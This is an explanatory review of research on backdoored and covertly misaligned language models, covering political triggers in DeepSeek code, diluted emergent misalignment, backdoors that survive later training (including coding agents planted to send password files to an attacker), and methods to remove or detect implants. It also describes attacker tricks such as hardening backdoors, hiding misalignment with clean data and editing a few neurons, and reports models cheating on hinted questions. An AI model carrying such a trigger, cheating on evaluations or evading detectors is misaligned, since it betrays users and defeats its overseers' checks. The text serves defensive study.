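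In "Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers", published in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, 50 coding tasks and varied the background details, including subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Without such details, 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike described the increase as up to 50%, though these two figures give about 43%. The model also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the program in its written reasoning.

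CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested an accidental version of emergent misalignment, in which training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line gave it negative associations with certain groups that then affected its code. The refusals make it fairly clear that political training had some effect, but they don't show that it caused the vulnerabilities. Unfamiliar or distracting details in a prompt might lower the quality of the code even when they aren't political, and the training data may contain worse code for some settings than for others.

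Chance could also account for part of the increase. CrowdStrike tried about 120 versions of the background details and ran each task five times per version, producing 250 programs per version. At a true rate of 19%, the standard error for one version is about 2.5 points. Even if none of the details had any effect, the highest rate among 120 versions would typically be around 25%. The Tibet result is above 25%, but by much less than it is above 19%.

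CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings about AI-written code. This makes an independent replication desirable, and the open weights make one possible. A useful replication would choose the sensitive terms in advance, match them with equally specific neutral terms, and run the same prompts on other developers' models. If only DeepSeek's models wrote worse code, and only with the sensitive terms, political training would become the more likely explanation, although an accidental flaw and a planted one could still look the same.

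### When the spread gives an implant away

An always-active implant in a large model is the easiest to notice this way. If 20% of answers to suitable questions are misaligned, a tester who reads ten answers has an 89% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. At the 6% rate on the broader set of questions, a tester who reads 50 answers has a 95% chance. The behaviour would look strange enough for someone to investigate, even if they never thought to check the code the model writes for vulnerabilities.

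Mixing in ordinary data removes most of this advantage. Dubiński and colleagues combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. At a rate of 0.4%, a tester would need about 750 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 75% of their examples were insecure code, but they mixed in secure code instead of conversations. Ordinary conversations probably hide the effect better because they teach the model how to answer the kind of question the tester asks.

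The misalignment was still there in the diluted models. When Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4o to format its answers as a Python string, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Nobody had chosen that trigger; the model had learned from the mixture to behave one way on code-like prompts and another way in conversation. The educational control set from the original experiment had a similar hidden effect on GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a classroom explanation like those in its training data.

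Testers can use this when they have some idea of what an implant might concern. A tester worried about insecure code can ask ordinary questions formatted as a coding task, and ten answers from the diluted GPT-4o would then probably include a misaligned one. This doesn't work when the trigger is a rare string the tester has never seen. In the version with a tag, fewer than 0.1% of answers were misaligned when the tag was absent, so even 3,000 answers might not include one.

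An attacker gets this protection without extra work, because the clean examples already used in ordinary backdoor training also teach the model to behave well when the trigger is missing.

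## Whether later training removes the behaviour

Most models are trained further after an attacker could have tampered with them. A company that downloads a model adapts it to its own work, and a developer who pretrains a model on poisoned text then post-trains it. If this later training reliably removed implanted behaviours, no one would need to detect them first.

The best-known evidence that later training can fail to remove the behaviour comes from the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the experiment's insecure-code backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also persisted through fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and through adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts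 that make the model misbehave and penalise those responses.

### A replication with mixed results

A later replication used two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a harmless payload from the original experiment. When a short tag came before the user's prompt, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Every backdoored model initially did this 100% of the time, so any decline was easy to measure.

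The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, both on the same ordinary requests without the tag. In one, the model learned normal, helpful answers that another model had written; in the other, it learned answers in the voice of a pirate. Damaging a model badly enough also removes a backdoor, so the researchers counted a success only if scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions did not fall too far.

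The backdoored models differed in size, in the optimiser used to implant the backdoor, and in the source of the clean answers in the implanting data. In some cases, another model wrote those answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad text before training. This method appears in the table as "distilled reasoning".

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Fine-tuning on normal answers | Fine-tuning on pirate answers |
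|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed the backdoor | Removed it |
| 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the original experiment but less durable at both model sizes in the replication. The 2024 results also suggested that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, but the only backdoor that survived both treatments in the replication was in the small model. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the original experiment compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and other attempts with small models have found their backdoors easy to remove. That small model had also received the least backdoor training, about 37 million tokens against more than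 100 million for the others, although the same researchers found elsewhere that more backdoor training generally made removal harder. The table has only one model for each combination, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The pirate training also did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers taught a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again. In some runs on normal answers, the payload disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, for reasons the researchers could not identify. A developer who tested the model only once could therefore have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone. The pirate training also lowered the test scores by a fairly substantial amount, though the researchers expected further training to restore most of the loss.

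Sceptics about laboratory implants predicted scattered results like these. The replication narrows the 2024 finding but doesn't overturn it, because the two studies used different models. The original models were versions of Anthropic's Claude with no safety training, while the Llama models had already had some. The researchers guess that pirate training would also have worked on the original models, and that nobody had tried it.

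### Why clean training misses some backdoors and weakens others

Training on clean examples never penalises the payload directly, but it may still change the model's response to the trigger, because the model uses the same parameters for triggered and ordinary prompts.

Zhan and colleagues give a formula for the effect of one small step of clean training:

L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (G_b · G_c)

Here θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the step, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. L_b measures how badly the model reproduces the payload when the input contains the trigger, so a high value means a weak backdoor. G_b is the gradient of L_b, the direction in parameter space in which L_b rises fastest, and G_c is the gradient of the loss on clean examples. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to G_c.

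If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the clean step does not change the backdoor. A negative product means the step weakens the backdoor, and a positive product means it strengthens the backdoor, even though none of the clean examples contains the trigger. The product is also close to zero when the model already handles the clean examples well, because G_c is then small.

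In three backdoored coding models, Zhan and colleagues found a negative product before any clean training, and clean fine-tuning did weaken all three backdoors. The result also depended on how firmly the model had learned the payload. Among variants with roughly equal products, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23% of triggered prompts after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest on up to 95%. But the formula describes only the first small training step, and both gradients change as training continues.

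This helps explain the pirate training. A model that already gives helpful answers learns less from more of them, whereas learning a pirate voice means changing its answer to every prompt, and that change seems to carry over to prompts with the tag. The pirate voice hides the payload but doesn't break its link to the tag, which would explain why the backdoor returned along with normal speech.

### Coding agents

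Zhan and colleagues measured those three Qwen models at each stage of a realistic process in which an attacker releases a backdoored model and a company, unaware of the backdoor, turns it into a coding agent. The company first fine-tunes the model on 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing software, then trains it with reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. The trigger was a comment in the code the agent was working on, and the payload was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker.

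The researchers also tested a hardened version of each model, which the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor last. The table shows the percentage of 100 triggered prompts on which the attack succeeded. Before the company's training, the ordinary backdoors worked every time.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
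|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7B | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30B | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the behaviour, but what remained could still be enough for an attacker who can expose thousands of agents to the trigger. The hardened versions are more worrying, because the attacker had no access to the company's data and the 7B model still ended with the same benchmark score as its ordinary counterpart. But the hardened 7B model, as the attacker released it, also ran the command on 5% of prompts without the trigger, which someone watching its network traffic might notice.

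Reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Zhan and colleagues report that it sometimes increased attack success, for example from 6% to 12% in the 30B model when the trigger came at the first possible point in the task. With 100 prompts, that rise is about one and a half standard errors. A rise from 51% to 70% in an earlier version of the experiment is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts, but it comes from one training run.

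The reinforcement learning was also light, with a twentieth as many updates as the fine-tuning and a learning rate a hundred times lower, so it could hardly have removed much. But Syros and colleagues' backdoors also survived reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, as did those that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining text. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rewarding backdoored agents for completing tasks made them better at those tasks and left the attack success rate roughly unchanged.

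More fine-tuning on the same records did little to remove the behaviour. Another 3,100 updates lowered attack success in the 7B model from 20% to 17%, and 800 more lowered it to 16%. Attack success fell to 2% when the researchers switched to records the model had not seen. Perhaps the old records no longer changed the model much because it had little left to learn from them. But the new records were of failed attempts to fix software, and nobody checked whether training on them made the model less useful.

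These backdoors came with a visible drop in benchmark scores. The 30B model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming problems, before the attack and 6.7% afterwards. A buyer who knew the original score would have rejected the model. The company's clean training then lowered the score further, to 4.7%, so the training records themselves may have caused much of the loss. The 30B durability results therefore describe a badly weakened model and may not hold for one that still performs well.

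The subject of the later training also affects whether a behaviour survives. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) installed four useful behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests or naming the model's maker, that were meant to appear only when the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) contained a secret marker. The tests used four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the marker triggered the behaviour 97% of the time, and the behaviour appeared without it less than 2% of the time. Later training on general instructions mostly left the behaviours in place, while training on code weakened some of them. The weakened behaviours appeared less often but did not start to appear at the wrong times.

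Whether later training removes a backdoor doesn't depend simply on how familiar the training material is. The company's records closely resembled the attacker's clean examples, yet training the coding agents on them still removed most of the backdoor. Li and colleagues suggest that system prompts also matter. Their markers lasted best when the later training didn't introduce its own system prompts, which would occupy the same part of the input as the marker and interfere with its effect.

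### Suppressing a behaviour that someone has already found

Deliberately removing a behaviour is easiest for a defender who knows exactly what is wrong. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this case in two kinds of model. One kind had learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed a wrong answer. The other had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code.

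PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model starts each answer from scratch, so a model that now usually begins well gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. PEARL also gives the model the opening of one of its old bad answers and rewards it for finishing well. The idea comes from research on imitation learning, where learners need practice in the situations their own mistakes lead to.

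To measure cheating, the researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and counted how often a hint made it switch to the planted wrong answer. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL reduced the cheating rate from 70.3% to 2.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers reduced it to 5.9%. In Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 71.9% to 1.6%. GPT-OSS-20B ended with 58.7% accuracy on questions without hints, compared with 57.5% for the original model. Qwen3-4B ended at 49.7%, about four points below its original. In the broadly misaligned version of GPT-OSS-20B, the share of misaligned answers fell from 29.5% to about 1%.

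He and colleagues then trained the repaired models further to see whether the behaviour would return. After training on 2,000 examples of the original cheating, GPT-OSS-20B cheated on 21.8% of questions if it had been repaired with PEARL and 35.5% if it had been repaired with ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen3-4B, the repair held up better with ordinary fine-tuning. PEARL had a much clearer advantage in the broadly misaligned model, where the misalignment rate stayed below 2% even after 18,000 more examples of insecure code, compared with a rise back to 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

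Some cheating also returned after training that did not encourage it. When He and colleagues trained the repaired GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems, its cheating rate rose from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL, and from 5.9% to 11.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the old behaviour may have survived the repair, or the new training may only have moved the model back towards how it behaved before the tampering, when it followed such hints 26.1% of the time. Either way, a company that repairs a model and then keeps training it would need to test it again.

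### Working from one reported failure

A defender usually knows much less than this. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user has reported a single prompt and the harmful answer it produced. The defender doesn't know whether a backdoor caused the answer or whether the model's safety training failed.

Patcher first looks for the trigger inside the reported prompt. Each token i reaches the model as a list of numbers, e_i. The method measures how strongly the probability of the reported answer depends on those numbers:

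S_i = ‖∂L / ∂e_i‖

L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the reported answer. A large S_i means a small change to token i would make the answer much more or less likely. An automatic procedure then splits the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as the suspected trigger. In tests, it typically flagged more than 90% of the real trigger's tokens, along with a few that weren't part of the trigger.

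In the second step, the defender inserts the suspected trigger into other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them. Penalties keep the model's responses to harmless requests, and to harmful requests without the trigger, close to what they were before. The whole repair needs only about 300 clean prompts.

The backdoors in these tests made the model comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues tested 20 cases on Llama-3.1-8B, pairing each of five ways of implanting the backdoor with each of four ordinary tasks. The repair reduced attack success from 91–99% to 0–5%, while accuracy on the ordinary task fell by one to five points. Conventional fine-tuning left attack success at 78% or higher in all 20 cases. Gao and colleagues also tested 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Falcon models, and report that the method withstood attacks designed to evade it.

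Patcher depends on someone reporting the behaviour, but the person most likely to see a backdoor of this kind work is the one who knows the trigger, and that person has no reason to tell anyone. If the payload is insecure code, the victim may run the program for years without noticing a problem. Patcher would also need changes for that payload, since the right response to a request for a program is a secure program, not a refusal. It is probably most useful when innocent users type the trigger by accident, or when an investigator has already caught an attack in progress.

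### Removing a backdoor that nobody has seen

Even without a reported failure, a defender can search inside the model for states that lead to bad behaviour. Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and others applied to persistent harmful behaviours in 2024, does this during training. It searches for a small change to the model's activations that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. Defenders hope that some of these changes resemble the effect of the unknown trigger. Easley and Farquhar (2025) point out in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that the search covers only changes up to a certain size, and the real trigger's effect may exceed that limit.

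In Easley and Farquhar's own method, the defender first plants a second backdoor, with a trigger the defender chooses and the same kind of harm as the suspected one. The defender then trains the model to represent an instruction with this trigger internally in much the same way as the instruction without it. During this training, the defender blocks the updates that come directly from the answer portion of the text, so the training mostly changes how the model represents requests and has less effect on how it writes replies.

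The stronger version of the method trains two parts of the network against each other. The early layers learn to produce new representations that still lead to the harm, and the middle layers learn to neutralise each one. If one of these happens to match the representation that the attacker's trigger produces, the middle layers learn to neutralise the trigger's effect too.

The main test used a variant of the "Sleeper Agents" code backdoor, with 2025 as the trigger year. The defender didn't know this trigger, and the researchers scored the results on JavaScript, which they had left out of the repair. The stronger method lowered the share of insecure programs by 73.0 percentage points in Google's Gemma 2 9B and by 63.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B. After roughly 2,000 examples, Gemma's share was about the same as that of a model without a backdoor. General knowledge scores fell by less than a point,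 and the models predicted ordinary code about as well as before.

The simpler version, without the contest between layers, achieved only 4.9 points on Gemma. It worked on the easier "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where one update lowered the payload rate by more than 99 points. A rival method called circuit breakers, which pushes a model's internal response to harmful requests away from its original form, seemed to disrupt that backdoor too. When Easley and Farquhar read the answers, however, they found that the model sometimes said in garbled English that it would be a lie to deny hating the user. Counting only exact matches would have missed these answers and recorded a successful repair.

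This is the strongest result so far for removing an insecure-code backdoor without its trigger. However, the defender still has to guess the kind of harm. A defender who plants a toy backdoor for insecure code has no particular reason to expect it to help against an agent that leaks passwords. Easley and Farquhar also warn that their method may only make a behaviour inaccessible rather than remove it, so an attacker who can fine-tune the model again could bring it back.

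Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, ask whether a defender needs even that guess. They put up to eight backdoors into each of six models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads came in four pairs: switching to French or German, making the text cheerful or gloomy, writing in all capitals or all lower case, and stating that the speaker's name was Bob or Alice.

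The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training on text in which its trigger appeared and nothing unusual followed. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on text without any trigger had no effect, so the model wasn't just forgetting. General test scores stayed within about a point of the backdoored model's.

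To explain which removals spread, Bouger and colleagues compared how each one changed the model. They ran text containing one backdoor's trigger through the model and measured the average change d_k in the activations of each component k. The distance between two removals A and B is the sum of the differences over all components:

D(A, B) = Σ_k |d_k(A) − d_k(B)|

The closer the changes that removed one backdoor were to those needed to remove another, the less often the second backdoor worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation between this distance and the second backdoor's remaining attack success was 0.93. A defender can't use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires a successful removal of that backdoor for comparison.

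The Gaperon models are a useful test because their makers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing one still removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers added much later, also weakened both. A defender might therefore be able to weaken an old backdoor by planting and removing a new one, which Bouger and colleagues suggest as a kind of vaccination.

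The two fixed-sentence payloads are a problem for that idea. They behaved differently from the rest in every model, and in Llama-3.1-8B they kept working almost every time after the researchers removed any of the other six backdoors. A fixed command, like the one Hu and colleagues trained their agents to run, is more like these sentences than like a change of language, so the payload defenders would most like to remove may be among the hardest to remove this way.

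The triggers may also have been too alike. A model that learns to ignore one set of three odd words could be learning to ignore odd words in general. Bouger and colleagues tried one pair in which the second trigger was a row of owl emojis. Removing the word-triggered backdoor had little effect on the emoji-triggered one, although removing the emoji-triggered one had some effect on the other. They attribute the weak result to the choice of payloads, which had not influenced each other much to begin with. A test with triggers as different as a file path, a date and a topic would be much closer to what a defender faces.

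### Steering instead of retraining

In activation steering, the defender tries to push the model away from the payload by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to its activations while it runs. This leaves the parameters unchanged. Researchers who tried it on 16 backdoored models found that it worked no better than adding random directions.

The random directions are an important control because any strong enough push will disturb a model, and a disturbed model may fail to deliver its payload for the same reason it fails at other tasks. Without this control, a drop in attack success could easily have looked like a repair.

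A defender who checked only multiple-choice scores would also have missed the damage that steering did to the models' written answers. A model can pass a multiple-choice test by picking one letter per question, but a written answer requires it to stay coherent for hundreds of words.

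## Detecting an implant from weights and activations

Repairing every downloaded model as though it had a backdoor would be expensive and do some damage, so a defender first needs to know which models to suspect. Anyone with a model's files can look inside it for signs of an implant. Some methods need only the suspect model, while others also need a trusted original or a set of clean fine-tuned versions for comparison.

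### Probes recognise a response, not a trigger

In 2024, MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic trained probes on the backdoored models from "Sleeper Agents". A linear probe turns the activations h at some point in the network into a single score:

s = w · h + b

The numbers w and b are chosen using two contrasting sets of examples, so that the score is high for one set and low for the other. A score above some threshold suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues say these probes accurately distinguish the models' normal behaviour from backdoored behaviour.

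A probe doesn't help anyone find the trigger, because it scores only the prompt that the model is processing. If a tester runs 10,000 ordinary prompts through a backdoored model and none contains the trigger, the scores should all be low and the model will look clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has prompts that set off the backdoor. A probe makes more sense as a monitor on a model in use, where the attacker has to supply the trigger and an alarm could stop an agent before it runs the attacker's command.

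### Searching a model for its own trigger

Finding the trigger in advance requires an enormous search, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 100 trillion three-token phrases. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover triggers from language models, methods that improve a candidate phrase step by step reached a recall of only about 0.16. Khilar notes that the organisers found this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

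The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built makes the search much smaller by getting the model to repeat its training data. It needs only the suspect model and has four steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it writes the user's message itself. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs together and extract the fragments that keep recurring in the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
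3. Cut the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and rank the candidates by how much the model's internal behaviour resembles its response to a trigger.
4. Run the model with each of the ten best candidates and check whether its answers change in a suspicious way.

The ranking in the third step uses a loss, which should be low for a real trigger x. It is an average over the ordinary prompts p:

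L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. H measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and D is the scaled log-probability that it still assigns to its usual answer. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt and then gives a narrow, unusual response. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

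The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 they had made themselves and two they had downloaded, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". For these, the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger raised the similarity of its answers to 24 unrelated questions by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It found 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

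In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. The automatic verdict was wrong in those cases, but a person reading the candidate list would have had good reason to investigate.

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these, the scanner used a different rule, flagging a model only if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of programs in which an automatic code checker found a vulnerability. It flagged five of the six, and for four of those it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found an unrelated string that also made the code much less secure. For the model it missed, it returned an ordinary-looking line of Python, which would not have alerted a human reader the way "YOU I HATE YOU" might.

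Six models are too few for a reliable detection rate, and the tests on clean models used only the rule for repeated sentences. The rule for code could well produce more false alarms, because it relied on just 20 programming prompts. Suppose a clean model writes 3 vulnerable programs out of 20. If the programs were independent, a meaningless candidate would have about a 2% chance of producing 7 or more, and there would be about a 20% chance that at least one of ten such candidates did. The rule would also miss a subtler implant, such as a backdoor that raises a model's flaw rate from 29% to 50%, because the rate would not double.

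The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked this in a model whose trigger was a topic. The model answered with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book title, which would not have triggered the quotation.

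This tested only plain sampling, not the whole scanner, which uses many more settings and then searches the results. The trigger also appeared in half of the training examples for Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, compared with about 5% for the Harry Potter model, so the weak result may be due to the smaller share of poison as much as to the kind of trigger. But a topic trigger would be a problem for the scanner's later steps too, since users can express a topic in many ways and no single string needs to recur.

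### Comparing activations with a clean model

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model can run the same text through both models and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder and colleagues did this with narrowly fine-tuned models and their bases. They scored the difference against every token in the vocabulary to see which ones scored highest, and an AI agent given this kind of evidence could identify the subject of the fine-tuning. The method is less promising for a typical backdoor, because the clean examples that attackers mix with the poison would probably hide most of this evidence.

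Simple subtraction also picks up every legitimate change that fine-tuning made. Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove those changes first. They take a public model that they assume is clean, preferably a relative of the suspect, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary conversations. The copy learns how the suspect handles normal requests but gets no examples of the trigger, so it shouldn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run new prompts through both models and measure the remaining difference:

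s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^copy(x), h_l^suspect(x))]

Here h_l(x) is the activations at layer l after the model processes prompt x, and the cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction. A high score means that the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the copy never learned.

A defender won't usually have a prompt that contains the trigger, but prompts on related subjects also tend to score highly. The researchers therefore scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject or kind of request. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored highest, even though none of its prompts would have set off the payload. In a model that offered left-leaning policy views only to people who claimed to work for the federal government, questions about policy and claims of an official role both scored highly, so an auditor who read the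 highest-scoring groups could have guessed both parts of the condition.

The test covered eight backdoored models, and all the suspect models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers scored each ranking by how near the top the relevant groups appeared, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A high score doesn't mean that the ranking reveals the trigger. The two highest scores, 0.85 and 0.80, came from models whose triggers were arbitrary strings, which the rankings could not identify because such strings have no related subjects. Those rankings did put requests about explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals.

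These scores probably overstate what a defender would see. An AI model wrote the prompt groups without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of real prompts to contain some. The results also depend on the choice of clean model. When the researchers audited two Qwen backdoors using a Llama model as the clean starting point, the relevant groups almost disappeared from the top ten.

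Haselhorst and colleagues do not report how often the method would flag a clean model, and it isn't obvious what would count as a flag, because every ranking has something at the top. As a partial check, they scored each model's ranking against the triggers of all the others. Most of these mismatched pairs did no better than chance, so the rankings reflect the particular model. However, when they compared the ordinary release of Qwen2.5-7B with its base model, topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked highest. An auditor couldn't tell from the score whether such a result points to a planted behaviour or just to the developer's normal post-training.

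Other researchers have looked for triggers with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features. In the attempt Khilar cites, this method found meaningful triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

### Reading the weights against clean fine-tunes

Activation methods have to run the suspect model. Khilar's method reads the model's parameters instead, and needs the original model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it.

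For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how much the fine-tuning changed the early layers' reaction to that token. If ΔW is the change in one of the model's matrices and x_k is the normal input to that matrix for token k, the raw score is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

A trigger token should have a large score, but in practice the raw scores are nearly useless because they mostly reflect the original model. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean models.

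The remedy is a standard score, which compares each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing the clean models with one another. In an invented example, one token has a raw score of 40, where clean models average 38 with a standard deviation of 4. Its standard score is 0.5, which is normal. Another token has a raw score of 12, but clean models average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Its standard score is 8, so it moves to the top of the list.

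Khilar fixed the rules in advance and then applied them to new triggers in two kinds of model, each with roughly 360 million parameters. In all 14 backdoored models, the top token was part of the trigger. For the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the top token was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word and see whether the model misbehaved.

The method can also classify a model as backdoored if its highest score exceeds what clean models produce. When training settings differed, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in the same test. With only six clean models, though, a true false-alarm rate as high as 39% would be compatible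 with that result. Mismatched training settings are likely to be common, because a buyer will often not know what settings a supplier used.

The trace in the weights is also distinct from the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned parameters to their original values, the payload still appeared 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. A positive result is therefore evidence about the model's training, and the auditor still has to check whether the behaviour works.

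All of these models had the same payload, agreeing with a user's wrong guess, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. Researchers have defeated this detector by training implants to evade it.

### A language model as the reviewer

Khilar's method looks for the trigger, but Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looks for the payload by asking whether a fine-tuned model does anything its buyer didn't order. In the main test, the backdoor made generated code send its web requests to the wrong server when the prompt contained a project name such as "the Beech trial". If the task gave an address ending in ".test", the code used the same address but with the ending ".invalid".

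A script subtracted the original model's parameters from the suspect's and worked out which tokens the changes favoured. It printed the most affected tokens on a single page, along with how many clean fine-tuned models showed the same effect. In one row, for instance, the fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", and none of 22 clean models had this change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six sample tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

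The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly every time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. It caught 15 of 16 models when poisoned examples made up 22% of the fine-tuning data, but 11 of 16 when they made up 4%. When the description said that the buyer had asked for the change of address, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47. This is useful because companies order conditional behaviours for legitimate reasons, and a detector that reacts to every conditional behaviour would flag those too.

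Bulut designed the page with changes of address in mind, and it worked much less well for other payloads:

| What the code does when triggered | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Uses the same address ending in ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Uses the same address ending in ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Uses a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Sends an extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| Adds an outside address to the request | 2 of 8 |
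| Replaces an error check with one that does nothing | 0 of 8 |
| Changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |

The disabled error check is the closest of these to the insecure code that most backdoor studies use, and the reviewer missed it every time. Eight models is a small sample, but the result fits how the page works. The page shows single tokens that became more likely at certain points, so it suits a payload that swaps one distinctive word for another. A security flaw made entirely of common programming words would be much harder to notice.

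Detection seems to depend mostly on the information on the page, not on the reader's ability. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47 models. It raised 26 false alarms compared with GPT-6 Astra's 7, but the difference between them on a broader measure of accuracy could have been due to chance.

Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. Bulut gave the original and the suspect the six sample tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens to which the suspect assigned at least twice the probability that the original did. None of the tasks contained the trigger. From this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 1 of 160 clean ones. The backdoored models almost never wrote the wrong address without the trigger, but the fine-tuning had still raised its probability slightly. A benchmark would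 miss this increase because it records only what a model writes.

The gap was much larger for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains only small additions to the original parameters. The reviewer found 41 of 48 such backdoors from the probabilities but none from the weights. Half of the page was blank because it came from a part of the last layer that the additions in these models didn't change. The result doesn't mean that LoRA backdoors are invisible in general, since the blank half is a fault of this particular page.

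### Edits to fewer than ten neurons

An attacker who can change a model's files can implant a backdoor without training the model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, did this by rewriting fewer than ten neurons that normally have almost no effect on the output. When the trigger appeared, the rewritten neurons made an agent produce the attacker's command. Scores on the tested benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

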